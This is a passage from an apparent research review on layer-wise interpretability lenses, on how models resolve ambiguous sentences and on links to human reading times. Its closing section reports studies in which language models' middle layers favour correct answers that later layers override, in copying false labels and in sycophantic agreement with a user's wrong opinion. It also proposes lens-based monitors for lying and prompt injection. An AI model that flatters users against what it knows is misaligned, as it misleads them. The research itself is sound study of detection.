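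Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They planted falsehoods in prompts and collected 25 cases where the model repeated the falsehood even though the lens still showed the correct word. Deleting the false word's lens direction restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Deleting a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word or the correct word, restored it in none. The experiment shows that the directions affect what the model writes, but the model would otherwise have said the deleted word, so this is weaker evidence about unspoken steps than the spider swap.

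Barez and colleagues say that the Jacobian lens is useful for interventions, while the older lenses largely are not. In Minerva, the Jacobian and logit lenses were nearly indistinguishable from 64% of the depth onwards, which suggests that this advantage depends on depth and may be small in later layers.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to open models that process images as well as text. Swapping intermediate concepts could redirect the models' answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning about a picture. The readable concepts were arranged differently in different models, so the boundaries at 38% and 92% in Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to other models.

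### What the lens may miss

The Jacobian lens has one vector for each token, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for whole words by averaging the model's vectors just before a given word would naturally follow. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with this variant changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, while swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. But the variant sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does. Huang and Wang instead represented each concept with a set of tokens, and their swaps generally worked better with larger sets.

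The readout is also just a list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has related them. Some readouts make no sense to a person, and the lens vectors active at one time account for at most about 10% of the variance in the stream. An audit that relies on the lens could therefore miss a plan that has no one-word name or that the model carries out automatically.

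The most important uncertainty for the dispute about depth is why the lens reveals little in the early layers. The model may need the first third of its layers to build concepts that it can put into words, which would favour the hierarchical account. Or the lens may fail there. The averaged Jacobian has to summarise the effects of all the remaining layers, which is hardest at the start. In the early layers, the lens vectors also lie close to a small number of directions, so the lens can distinguish few words even if the stream contains many.

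Classifiers do find information at those depths. In Minerva, a classifier could tell true from false statements with 77% accuracy at layer 10 of 32, but deleting the direction it used restored none of the correct answers. The early traces of a speaker's expertise that Okamoto and Sarti found in Llama 3.3 likewise had almost no effect on the output. Both results fit the idea that early layers hold information in a form that doesn't yet affect the model's output. They don't prove it, because each experiment changed only the direction the researchers had found, and the model may have been using others.

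## Ambiguous words and sentences

Many words and unfinished sentences have more than one possible meaning. A model has to keep several readings open, or choose one and revise it if it proves wrong. In the refinement account, a reading should exist early and later layers should correct it. In the hierarchical account, the model should settle the parts before it has a reading that later steps can use.

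### One reading at a time or several

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. When they reach "ran", they discover that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads the reader towards a wrong interpretation. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the mistake.

Lyn Frazier's garden-path model explains the mistake with a serial parser, which builds one grammatical structure at a time. The parser tries the simplest structure first (minimal attachment) and adds new words to the current clause where it can (late closure). Late closure puts "the deer" in the same clause as "hunted". Meaning and context affect the reading later, and if the structure fails, the reader has to reanalyse the sentence. *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension* (Frazier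 and Rayner, 1982) supported the model with eye-tracking data, including longer first fixations where the ambiguity ends.

MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg proposed a constraint-based alternative in 1994. In models of this kind, the reader considers several structures in parallel, and every available clue immediately strengthens or weakens them. For example, "hunted" often takes an object, and deer are a likely one. The reader then revises by re-ranking structures already under consideration.

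Keeping several readings also helps with prediction. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, note that the most accurate prediction averages over all possible structures, or parses:

p(next word) = sum over parses s of p(next word | s) × p(s)

Suppose that after "the deer" the object reading has a probability of 90% and the subject reading 10%, and that "ran" has a probability of 0.1% under the object reading and 5% under the subject reading. A parallel reader gives "ran" a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59%. A serial reader with only the object reading gives it 0.1%. Once "ran" appears, the parallel reader's probability for the subject reading rises to 0.005 / 0.0059, or 85%, with no separate repair step.

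In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted" but turns out to be the subject of "ran." Training rewards accurate prediction, which favors keeping both readings open until the sentence settles the question. A language model can't go back and revise its representation of "the deer" as a person might, so only "ran" and later positions can represent the correction.

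### Features for both readings

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the two readings inside Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and repeated the main tests on Gemma 2 2B. They used 24 unfinished sentences of each of these kinds:

| Unfinished sentence | Next token if the last noun is an object | Next token if it is a subject |
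|---|---|---|
| "After the politician signed the bill" | Comma | "was" |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | Full stop | "was" |

Both models preferred the object reading for the first kind and the subject reading for the second. Hanna and Mueller then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected this preference. In the early layers these were mostly detectors for single words, such as "the". In the later layers they included features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. This order fits the hierarchical account, although some of the word detectors had no obvious connection to either reading.

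To test the grammatical features, the researchers switched off the object features at "bill" and switched on the subject features. They also moved the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". Pythia's preference reversed, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The opposite change worked on the guitarist sentences. The results held on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each kind.

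Without any intervention, at least some sentences activated features for both readings at once. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, and the two averages could not add up to more than 100% if every sentence had activated features for only one reading. The mean activations were between 0.27 and 0.41, well below the value of 2.0 that the researchers used to force a reading.

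A second test is less convincing. Hanna and Mueller trained probes to identify the grammatical relation between the verb and the last noun. Except at the last layer, where they worked poorly, the probes gave both readings a moderate probability. But they also gave some probability to the wrong reading when the sentence allowed only one, as in "After the politician arrived the bill", so some of the apparent ambiguity may come from the probes. The autoencoder could have a similar effect. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that autoencoder features changed sharply between garden-path and ordinary sentences, while one component of an alternative method hardly changed.

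### What happens to the wrong reading

People sometimes keep part of the wrong interpretation. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, they often answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma such questions to see whether it repaired its first interpretation, by selecting among the subject and object features it had already computed, or reanalyzed the sentence, by working out the grammar again.

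They found little sign of either. Gemma answered 71% of the questions correctly for the first kind of sentence and 83% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. But the features behind its answers almost never overlapped with those behind its original reading (0.2% and 0%), and changing the original features had little effect on its accuracy. The most influential features simply promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of them were active on phrases like "Of course".

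This evidence is incomplete because the features from the first experiment accounted for only 23% and 7% of Gemma's original preferences. The two tasks also end in different words, so some of the features closest to the output would differ even if the model used the same grammatical analysis for both.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) shows that the wrong reading can persist even if the model doesn't use it to answer questions. Ding gave models a garden-path sentence followed by an unrelated fragment, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". On average across 22 models, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds that the model would treat "the baby" as the object of "washed", compared with controls for punctuation and verb. This was about three quarters of the effect of "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the deer really is the object.

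Ding used activation patching to locate the source of the effect in nine of the models. Ding replaced the vectors at "the deer" with those from the version of the sentence with a comma, which makes the deer clearly a subject. On average, 37% of the effect remained, and in the two largest models almost none did. Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. Those later vectors carried the corrected reading instead, which made the models better prepared for another sentence of the same kind.

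So the models keep the old reading at one position and the corrected one at another. They can use both when processing later text, which is closer to a parallel theory than to a serial one. No layer changes the earlier vector after the model reads "ran", so the correction isn't refinement in the sense of this dispute.

### When a question reads "bank" too early

Single words can mislead readers in the same way. *Recovery from Misinterpretations* (2020) tested people on sentences such as "The ball was crowded", where the last word shows that the ball is a dance. An ambiguous word can cause problems for a language model even if the clue comes before it.

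*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) tested Gemma 2 9B on prompts in which someone with a fishing rod sees a bank. The researchers asked the model in one version whether the bank was a geographical feature and in another whether it was a financial institution, and it scored only if it answered both correctly. Its accuracy was almost perfect, but fell sharply when they added unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Adding such sentences had the same effect when the model had to accept that a country had renamed its capital, or infer a person's gender from the fact that they were somebody's grandmother or grandfather.

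Lepori and colleagues explain these errors as a race between two processes. Across the layers, the vector at "bank" takes in information from "fishing rod", while the positions in the question take in information from "bank". Suppose the question's positions take in most of that information in layers 10 to 20. They get the right meaning if the vector at "bank" represents a riverbank by layer 8, but an unsettled one if the unrelated sentences delay this until layer 24. Putting "bank" earlier in the text doesn't prevent the error, because the question's positions can't use results from deeper layers.

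Several measurements suggest that the question's tokens stop taking in information from the rest of the text at about layer 20, near the middle of the network. Attention to the ambiguous word peaked in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the clue reduced accuracy, and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences increased it, but both effects occurred only in the first half of the layers. The logit lens also began to separate correct answers from wrong ones at about layer 20. Its readout favoured "no" in the first half of the layers and "yes" in the second, whatever the right answer was, so the switch from "no" to "yes" was not a correction. Only the size of the lead for "yes" indicated which answer the model would give.

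The researchers then tried to change the outcome of the race by replacing the vector at the ambiguous word:

| Replacement | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The vector from the same layer of a prompt without unrelated sentences | Clear improvement |
| The vector from a later layer of the same run, moved to an earlier layer | Clear improvement |
| The same, but held constant over the layers in between | Similar improvement |
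| The original vector with a little random noise | Slight improvement |

In the third test, the researchers held the inserted vector constant across some layers, so it received no extra processing there. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the settled meaning available earlier. For words with two meanings, moving a vector from a later layer to an earlier one raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

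However, the researchers counted a pair of questions as fixed if any combination of layers worked for it. No single combination fixed nearly as many pairs, and moving late vectors into the earliest layers often did harm. The noise test also allowed many attempts, but its noise was at most about 5% of the size of the original values, probably a much smaller change than replacing one layer's vector with another's. The experiments therefore support the explanation, but it probably accounts for fewer errors than they suggest.

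Lepori and colleagues also inserted the vectors into another prompt that asked the model to describe the word. With "spring" in the sense of a water source, the description changed with depth:

| Layer the vector came from | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | A software framework called Spring |
| 6 | The season |
| 8 | A natural source of water |

This looks like a default guess that later layers correct, but the default meaning may have come from the second forward pass that the model used to write each description. The vector itself may have held little more than the word "spring". The tuned lens has a similar problem when it shows common words at the first layer.

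The race supports part of each account. The answer depends on an intermediate result, the meaning of "bank", as the hierarchical account predicts. But the layers also refine that meaning gradually, and an unfinished version can be used in processing the question. Improvements after about the middle of the network come too late to help with the question. Results on Llama 2 13B were similar. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, information about "bank" stopped reaching the question at about layer 10, so this limit seems to depend on relative depth. The feedback design of Fan and colleagues, which gives early layers access to later layers' results from previous positions, might avoid such errors, and Lepori and colleagues suggest a similar remedy.

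### A blend of two countries

Neither experiment measures how quickly a model commits to one reading. For this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used inputs whose ambiguity the researchers could adjust. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and added a country name whose embedding was a mixture of two:

mixed embedding = (1 - α) e_B + α e_A

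If A is France and B is Japan, α = 0 gives Japan, α = 1 gives France, and α = 0.5 gives an equal blend. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured how far the vector had moved from its value for pure Japan towards its value for pure France. In symbols, this projection share is

share = (h(α) - h_B) · (h_A - h_B) / |h_A - h_B|^2

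where h_A and h_B are the vectors for the pure inputs in the same sentence and layer. If h_B is (0, 0), h_A is (4, 0) and the mixed input gives (3, 2), the share is 12 / 16, or 0.75. The measure ignores the second number, so a share of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the vector lies halfway between the two countries. It could have moved somewhere else entirely.

At the embedding, the share equals α by construction. In the early layers, it was still roughly proportional to α. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near 0 or 1, switching abruptly between them at a threshold value of α. The measure doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so this is independent evidence that something changes where the lens's readouts become meaningful.

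The change with depth was more gradual than the final switch suggests. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α had to increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%. If the share simply equals α, this width is 0.8. In the model it fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth. A series of small steps could produce this result. Suppose that each layer changes a share s to

s^2 / (s^2 + (1 - s)^2)

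A share of 0.60 grows to 0.69, then 0.83, then 0.96, while a share of 0.40 shrinks towards zero just as fast. A small initial lead becomes a clear choice over several layers rather than in any single one.

The average share could also be 0.5 if half of the sentences resolved to France and half to Japan, so the researchers examined individual sentences at the most ambiguous value of α. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the network, the share for the part of the vector along the two countries' lens directions had mostly moved close to 0 or 1, while the share for the rest of the vector often remained in between. Somewhat later, the shares for both parts had separated into two groups.

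This course fits neither account well in its simplest form. The early layers preserve the mixture instead of making a guess that later layers correct. Nor does the model build the choice out of simpler parts, since information about both countries is there from the start. The process is more like the competition between WORK and WORD in the 1981 reading model, where small differences grow until one candidate wins. The refinement account could describe the steps of that competition, and the hierarchical account what the model does with the winner.

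The inputs were artificial, since no real token is half France and half Japan. A model trained only on real tokens may move such a blend towards the nearest real token. By contrast, both readings of the unfinished sentence "After the politician signed the bill" are possible until the next word appears. A model that kept only one reading would predict that word less accurately, which may be why Pythia kept features for both active in its later layers.

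## Where a model settles a word and how long people read it

Depth in a transformer is only a rough substitute for time in a reader, but researchers can test how rough. Surprisal theory holds that a less probable word takes longer to read, and a lens can give every word a surprisal at every layer. If the layers go through something like the stages of reading, surprisal from early layers should match fast measures of reading, and surprisal from late layers should match slow ones. The studies use these measures:

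| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| First fixation duration | How long the eyes rest on a word when they first land on it |
| Gaze duration | All the time on a word before the eyes first leave it |
| Go-past time | The time from first landing on a word until the eyes move past it, including any return to earlier words |
| Total reading time | All the time on a word, including later visits |
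| Self-paced reading | How long a reader keeps a word on the screen before pressing a key for the next one |
| Maze task | How long a reader takes to choose which of two words continues the sentence |
| N400 | A negative brain potential that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears |

### Surprisal from every layer

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied the logit lens to every layer of 30 models, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. They first predicted each human measurement from the length and frequency of the word and its neighbours, and from the surprisal of the two words before it. Then they added the word's own surprisal at one layer and calculated how much the prediction improved. Per word, the gain in log-likelihood is

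gain = 1/2 × ln(unexplained variance without surprisal / unexplained variance with it)

If surprisal removes 2% of the unexplained variance, the gain is 0.0101 nats, or 10.1 thousandths of a nat (millinats). Some of the average gains with the tuned lens, multiplied by 1,000, were:

| Texts and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 8.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
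| Natural Stories, Maze task | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 30.5 | 22.6 | 8.8 |
| ZuCo, N400 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.9 | 12.9 | 14.0 |

The two rows for Natural Stories are the best evidence for a match between layer depth and time. The texts are the same, but self-paced reading fits the early layers and the slower Maze task fits the late ones. ZuCo contains eye movements and brain activity recorded from the same people at the same time, and the N400 again fits later layers than gaze duration does.

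Besides timing, two features of the Maze task could also explain this result. Readers have to pick the word that can come next, which is close to what a model's last layer is trained to do. They also have to use the context before they move on, while in ordinary reading some of the processing of a word happens after they have moved on to the next one. Kuribayashi and colleagues discuss this second explanation.

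The link between slow measures and late layers has exceptions. For the filler sentences, which came from an experiment on grammar, even gaze duration fitted the late layers best. For the N400 on another set of sentences, the last fifth of the layers fitted best with the tuned lens, and the first fifth with the logit lens. In an earlier version of the paper, Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested a later brain response, the P600, and the time readers spent on a word when they came back to it. With these measures included, the link did not hold.

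A follow-up study by Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) found the opposite alignment in sentences with difficult grammar. Early layers fit ordinary reading better, while late layers better fit the slowdown in hard constructions, according to the summary in Hayakawa and Saggion's *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026). Kuribayashi and colleagues also measured how far a model's prediction moved between its first and last layers. Adding this measure to surprisal improved the fit to reading times for garden-path sentences.

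*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) notes that surprisal alone greatly underestimates how much people slow down on garden path sentences and doesn't predict which kinds slow them most. The paper attributes the difficulty to the change in readers' beliefs about the sentence's structure, whatever the words are. That would favor the late layers if they carry more of the structure, but also if they simply make better use of context.

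### Vectors instead of surprisal

A lens reduces a layer to one number per word. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, predicted reading times from the whole vector instead. They used mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, and eye-tracking data in five languages. The table shows how far each predictor reduced the mean squared error on the Provo corpus of short English passages, in squared milliseconds:

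| Measure | Surprisal from the output | Vector from the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 2.3 | 17.9 (layer 2) |
| Gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 (layer 2) |
| Total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 (layer 2) |

Early vectors did better than surprisal on the two early measures but worse on total reading time. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that early layers keep the information about word forms and local grammar that readers need first.

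The pattern varied with the language and the texts. On a second set of English texts, and in Hebrew, an early vector also predicted total reading time better than surprisal did. In Greek, Russian and Turkish, surprisal was the better predictor of gaze duration, and in Turkish the best vector did worse than word length and frequency alone.

A vector of 2,048 numbers can also fit reading times for reasons that have little to do with the model's training. A vector from an early layer identifies the current word almost perfectly, so a regression can learn which words people read slowly. The study did not include an untrained network for comparison, and other researchers have found that vectors from untrained networks achieve much of the same fit.

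The depth of the best layer also depended on the predictor. In the same model, the vectors usually worked best near the bottom, while surprisal from the logit lens usually worked best near the top, even for gaze duration. If layer 2 and layer 24 can both be the best match for gaze duration, the match is weak evidence about when a reader carries out each step of processing.

### Readers with smaller vocabularies

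Hayakawa and Saggion asked whether the matching depth also depends on the reader. They used data from people who read English texts as a second language, and compared the quarter who scored highest on a vocabulary test with the quarter who scored lowest. For each of 12 models, they calculated a predictive depth. Like the expected layer in the BERT study, this is a weighted average of layers, but the weights are gains in predicting reading times. They divided it by the number of layers to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

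Predictive depth was greater for the low-vocabulary readers in 10 of the 12 models for gaze duration, but in only four for total reading time. Hayakawa and Saggion tentatively explain this using Stanovich's interactive-compensatory model, in which weaker readers rely on context. They suggest that because late layers also rely on context, weaker readers might resemble those layers sooner.

The average difference was 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model. Two of the three Gemma models account for almost two thirds of it. The 12 models were also tested on the same texts and readers, so their results are not independent. The difference between total reading time and gaze duration was larger and more consistent. Total reading time had a greater predictive depth in all 12 models for strong readers and in 10 for weak readers.

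### Resolution depth

All of these studies look for a layer that suits a whole set of data. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, instead gave every word a depth of its own. They used the tuned lens to follow a word's surprisal from the embedding, s_0, to the output of the last layer, s_L. The change between layers i-1 and i counts as happening halfway between them, at the relative depth

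v_i = (i - 1/2) / L

The word's resolution depth, D, is the average of these positions, weighted by the size of each change:

D = sum over i from 1 to L of v_i × |s_i - s_{i-1}| / sum over i from 1 to L of |s_i - s_{i-1}|

In a model with four layers, the positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Here are three invented words that all start with a surprisal of 12 and end with 4:

| Word | Surprisal from s_0 to s_4 | Size of each change | D |
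|---|---|---|---|
| Settled early | 12, 6, 5, 4, 4 | 6, 1, 1, 0 | 0.22 |
| Settled late | 12, 12, 11, 10, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 6 | 0.78 |
| Found, lost and found again | 12, 4, 4, 8, 4 | 8, 0, 4, 4 | 0.44 |

For the first word, D = (6 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.625) / 8 = 0.22. Surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for all three words because their final surprisals are equal. The third word shows that D counts a step away from the right word the same as a step towards it, so a medium D could come from steady improvement or from a reversal.

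Riccio and Maturo tested D on 81,957 words from eight English corpora, using ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. The main measure was go-past time in the six eye-tracking corpora and reading time in the two self-paced ones. Their baseline regression included word length, frequency, bigram surprisal, the final surprisal and entropy, the total change across layers, and surprisal from the best single layer. They then added D for the word and the word before it, and measured how much predictions improved on texts not used to fit the regression.

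The average gain was 0.26 millinats per word (p = 0.001). People spent slightly longer reading words that the models settled late and the words that followed them.

### How small the effect is

By the formula for the gain, 0.26 millinats corresponds to removing about 0.05% of the unexplained variance in reading times. Final surprisal gained about 12 millinats over the simplest predictors, 46 times as much. The effect for GPT-2 on OneStop, a corpus of newspaper articles, was among the strongest. There, a one-standard-deviation increase in D lengthened go-past time on the word by about 1%, or 3 milliseconds if the word took 300, and slightly more on the next word.

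The gain also depends heavily on the corpus:

| Corpus | Words | Average gain in millinats per word |
|---|---|---|
| GECO (a novel) | 33,624 | 0.08 |
| OneStop | 25,359 | 0.51 |
| Natural Stories | 9,237 | 0.55 |
| ZuCo | 4,711 | 0.30 |
| UCL, self-paced | 3,874 | 0.36 |
| Provo | 2,115 | -0.12 |
| MECO | 1,732 | -0.20 |
| UCL, eye tracking | 1,305 | -1.30 |

OneStop and Natural Stories contain 42% of the words but supply about 85% of the total gain. The pooled average counts every word equally, so it shows that D helped on this collection of texts. A random-effects analysis treats the corpora as a sample and estimates the average gain over other corpora of the same kind. The estimate was only 0.07, and the true average could easily be zero (p = 0.37). However, the estimate is sensitive to the smallest corpus. The two UCL corpora share many sentences, and counting them as one raises the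 estimate to 0.21 (p = 0.057).

The results also differ between model families. GPT-2's gain almost disappears without OneStop, and Pythia's becomes insignificant without Natural Stories. GPT-2's predictions got worse on Natural Stories. Only OPT keeps its gain without either corpus. If late settling marked words that are hard for people in general, one would expect the families to be more alike in where it helps.

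### Shuffled layers and untrained networks

Part of the problem in small corpora is that any extra predictor, even a useless one, tends to make predictions on new text slightly worse. Riccio and Maturo therefore shuffled the layers, kept the output last, and recalculated D. The shuffled D has the same drawback but no information about where the changes happen. It gave no gain overall (-0.016 millinats). The true D did better than the shuffled D in seven of the eight corpora, and the random-effects estimate of the difference was 0.23 (p = 0.016). This is the best evidence that the effect is real, though the range they predict for a new corpus still includes zero.

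They also tested four untrained networks. Tuned lenses exist only for trained models, so they used the logit lens. The untrained networks gained nothing (-0.03), while trained models read the same way gained 0.22. But the trained models' gain fell to 0.01 when they left out the embedding. The comparison therefore rules out architecture as the cause of the overall effect, but that effect lies mostly in the first step, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the later layers. The main result depends on the tuned lens, and the latest version of the tuned lens paper describes the published lenses as severely undertrained.

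One simpler version of D is the layer after which the model's top-ranked word never changes, which is perhaps the most natural meaning of "settling". It did not help to predict reading times (-0.004). Another is a word's average surprisal over all layers, which doesn't depend on the order of the layers. It helped (0.14), and once the regression included it, D added 0.10, which was no longer significant (p = 0.067).

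Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for why readers slow down on words the model settles late. Either some predictions need more computation, which takes readers more time, or readers' own probabilities differ from those of any single layer and a mixture of layers comes closer to them. The success of the plain average favours the second explanation. A reader whose expectations lay between a bigram model's and GPT-2's would slow down on late-settled words without doing any extra computation.

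Among words with similar final surprisal, those the model settled late tended to be shorter and more common, such as "and", "in" and "to", so they are not obviously difficult. Gupta and colleagues found that function words appear early, but they looked at words that the model finally ranked first, while the reading data uses whatever word the writer chose. Many of the late words begin a new phrase, and a model may need the wider context to tell that one is about to begin.

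### Layers and brain recordings

Brain studies usually predict activity from a layer's whole vector, which raises some of the same problems as the vectors in *Probing for Reading Times*. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) cites several earlier studies in which the middle layers matched recordings best. It removed one linguistic property at a time from the vectors. Removing information about sentence structure, such as the depth of the syntactic tree, changed the pattern across layers most.

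Newer models also show the peak in the middle layers. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), three models, including Gemma-2 and GPT-OSS, matched the brain activity of people in conversation best at intermediate layers. During listening, the match with the primary auditory cortex rose again near the output. This fits poorly with a simple ordering in which later layers match later stages of brain processing, because the primary auditory cortex handles sound at an early stage.

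Recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain can show order in time, which a middle peak doesn't. Neuroscience News describes a study in which people listened to a 30-minute story. Deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 corresponded to later activity, particularly in Broca's area and other language regions. This compares depth with time more directly than reading speed does, because it follows the response to the same word over time.

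### Two explanations for one correlation

The hierarchical and refinement accounts both predict that early layers match fast responses and late layers match slow ones, because in both accounts later layers use more context. Even a strong and universal match would therefore not favor either account. It could arise because readers and models both identify words before combining them, on the hierarchical account, or because both start with a rough expectation and improve it, on the refinement account.

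Kuribayashi and colleagues measured this growth in context. Surprisal from early layers resembled that of a bigram model, while surprisal from late layers resembled that of a large model with full context. But a tuned lens can produce bigram predictions from a vector that identifies only the current word. So the fit between early layers and reading times may show only that reading speed depends on local word patterns, not that the model made a guess at that depth.

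The choice of layer is another weakness. Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer for each model and dataset and judged its fit on the same data, so an 80-layer model had 80 chances to match readers while a 12-layer model had 12. They therefore counted the internal layers that beat the best final-layer result in the same family of models. In most of the larger models about 80% did, so the advantage doesn't come from a few lucky layers. Hayakawa and Saggion chose the layer using 11 texts and tested it on a twelfth. The chosen layer beat the final layer in 21 of 24 comparisons, but even the largest improvement over word length and frequency only reduced the typical error from about 9.4% to 9.1%.

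Larger models predict text better, but surprisal from their final layers usually fits reading times worse. Riccio and Maturo found that surprisal improved reading-time predictions less as model size increased in 18 of 24 comparisons. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that this trend mostly reversed when they used each model's best internal layer, and they conclude that large models contain smaller models that are more human-like. The internal layers helped most with long, rare words, which large models predict more confidently than people do. For Maze task data on Natural Stories, larger models still fit worse at every depth.

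So the last layers of a large model may improve its prediction while making it less like a human reader's. That fits the idea that the model refines its guesses, but it means reading times are a poor guide to what those layers do. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) makes an even stronger claim in its title, since an n-gram model predicts a word from only the last few words.

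The match with reading times also appears in models that aren't transformers. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, studied Mamba, a model that reads one token at a time and updates a memory at each layer. For every token, each layer sets a timestep, which controls how much the new input replaces the old memory. In one 64-layer version, the timestep at layer 41 alone explained 22% of the variance in self-paced reading times, about as much as GPT-2's surprisal. In a 24-layer version, the first few layers and several near the top still helped predict reading times after the researchers controlled for surprisal, but most of the middle layers added nothing. Reading times evidently correlate with many internal quantities that respond to long words, rare words and the starts of phrases.

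Riccio and Maturo propose experiments that change how much computation it takes to predict a word while keeping the word's probability the same. For instance, people might read "Austin" after a sentence that names Texas and after one that mentions only Dallas, with the word equally likely in both. If they read it more slowly in the second case, the extra step of inferring Texas from Dallas would have slowed them down.

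## Right in the middle layers, wrong at the output

If layers refine a guess, a lying model might form the true answer first and overwrite it in later layers. A monitor could look for this by comparing the middle layers with the output. Researchers have found true answers that disappear in late layers, but the first clear cases involved imitation rather than lying.

### Examples with the wrong labels

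Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item to classify. In one version every label was wrong in a consistent way, so "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" might all be labelled "sport" before the model had to label "beet". The researchers used the logit lens to read a prediction at every layer of 11 models.

Accuracy with correct and with false examples was similar in the early layers and then split at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all of the 14 main datasets. Switching off the late layers gave these average accuracies:

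| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so removing these layers had a clear effect only in GPT-J. GPT-J's middle layers were right more often than its output, but even the shortened model was right less than half the time.

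Attention caused most of the damage. Switching off only GPT-J's late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only its late feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. They scored each head by

score = attention to same-class labels - attention to other labels / (number of classes - 1)

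With three classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after other vegetables and 0.2 on the remaining labels scores 0.6 - 0.2/2, or 0.5. A head that gives each class the same attention scores zero. Removing the five heads with the highest scores closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and false examples on average, with little loss when the examples were correct. The researchers chose these heads using only the toy task with vegetables and sports, so the same heads matter in quite different tasks.

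The lens curve looks like a good guess that late layers spoil, as a refinement account of deception would predict. But the copying depends on an intermediate result, as in the hierarchical account. A head can copy the label of "tomato" for "beet" only if the model has already grouped the two together. Halawi and colleagues suggest that this is why the heads sit in late layers.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and found the same pattern in more models, including a small version of BLOOM. They also used the idea to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model is processing.

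Later work suggests that copying a particular false label is only part of the explanation. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used examples labelled with the nonsense words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", followed by an item that described a dog. Four models gave these five words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. There was no single false label to copy, so Liu argues that the models treat the labels they have seen as the list of permitted answers.

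### When the user is wrong

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, is closer to deception because the model may know enough to correct the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice exam questions. Seven models with up to about 8 billion parameters agreed with it 64% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the preference for the user's answer taking over at about layer 19. But the correct answer had not gained a strong lead at any earlier layer, so the late layers had little to overwrite.

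*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens before that point. It used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, but wrongly after the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". The logit lens showed each of the four options staying near 25% probability through layer 16. After that, the probability of the correct answer rose if the user had given no opinion, while the probability of the user's answer rose if they had given one.

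Next, one layer at a time, the researchers copied the last token's vector from the run without an opinion into the run with one. This began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. To check whether the vector already contained the answer by then, they repeated the test with prompts that contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped. In these prompts, copying the vector had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last position about five layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens cannot detect.

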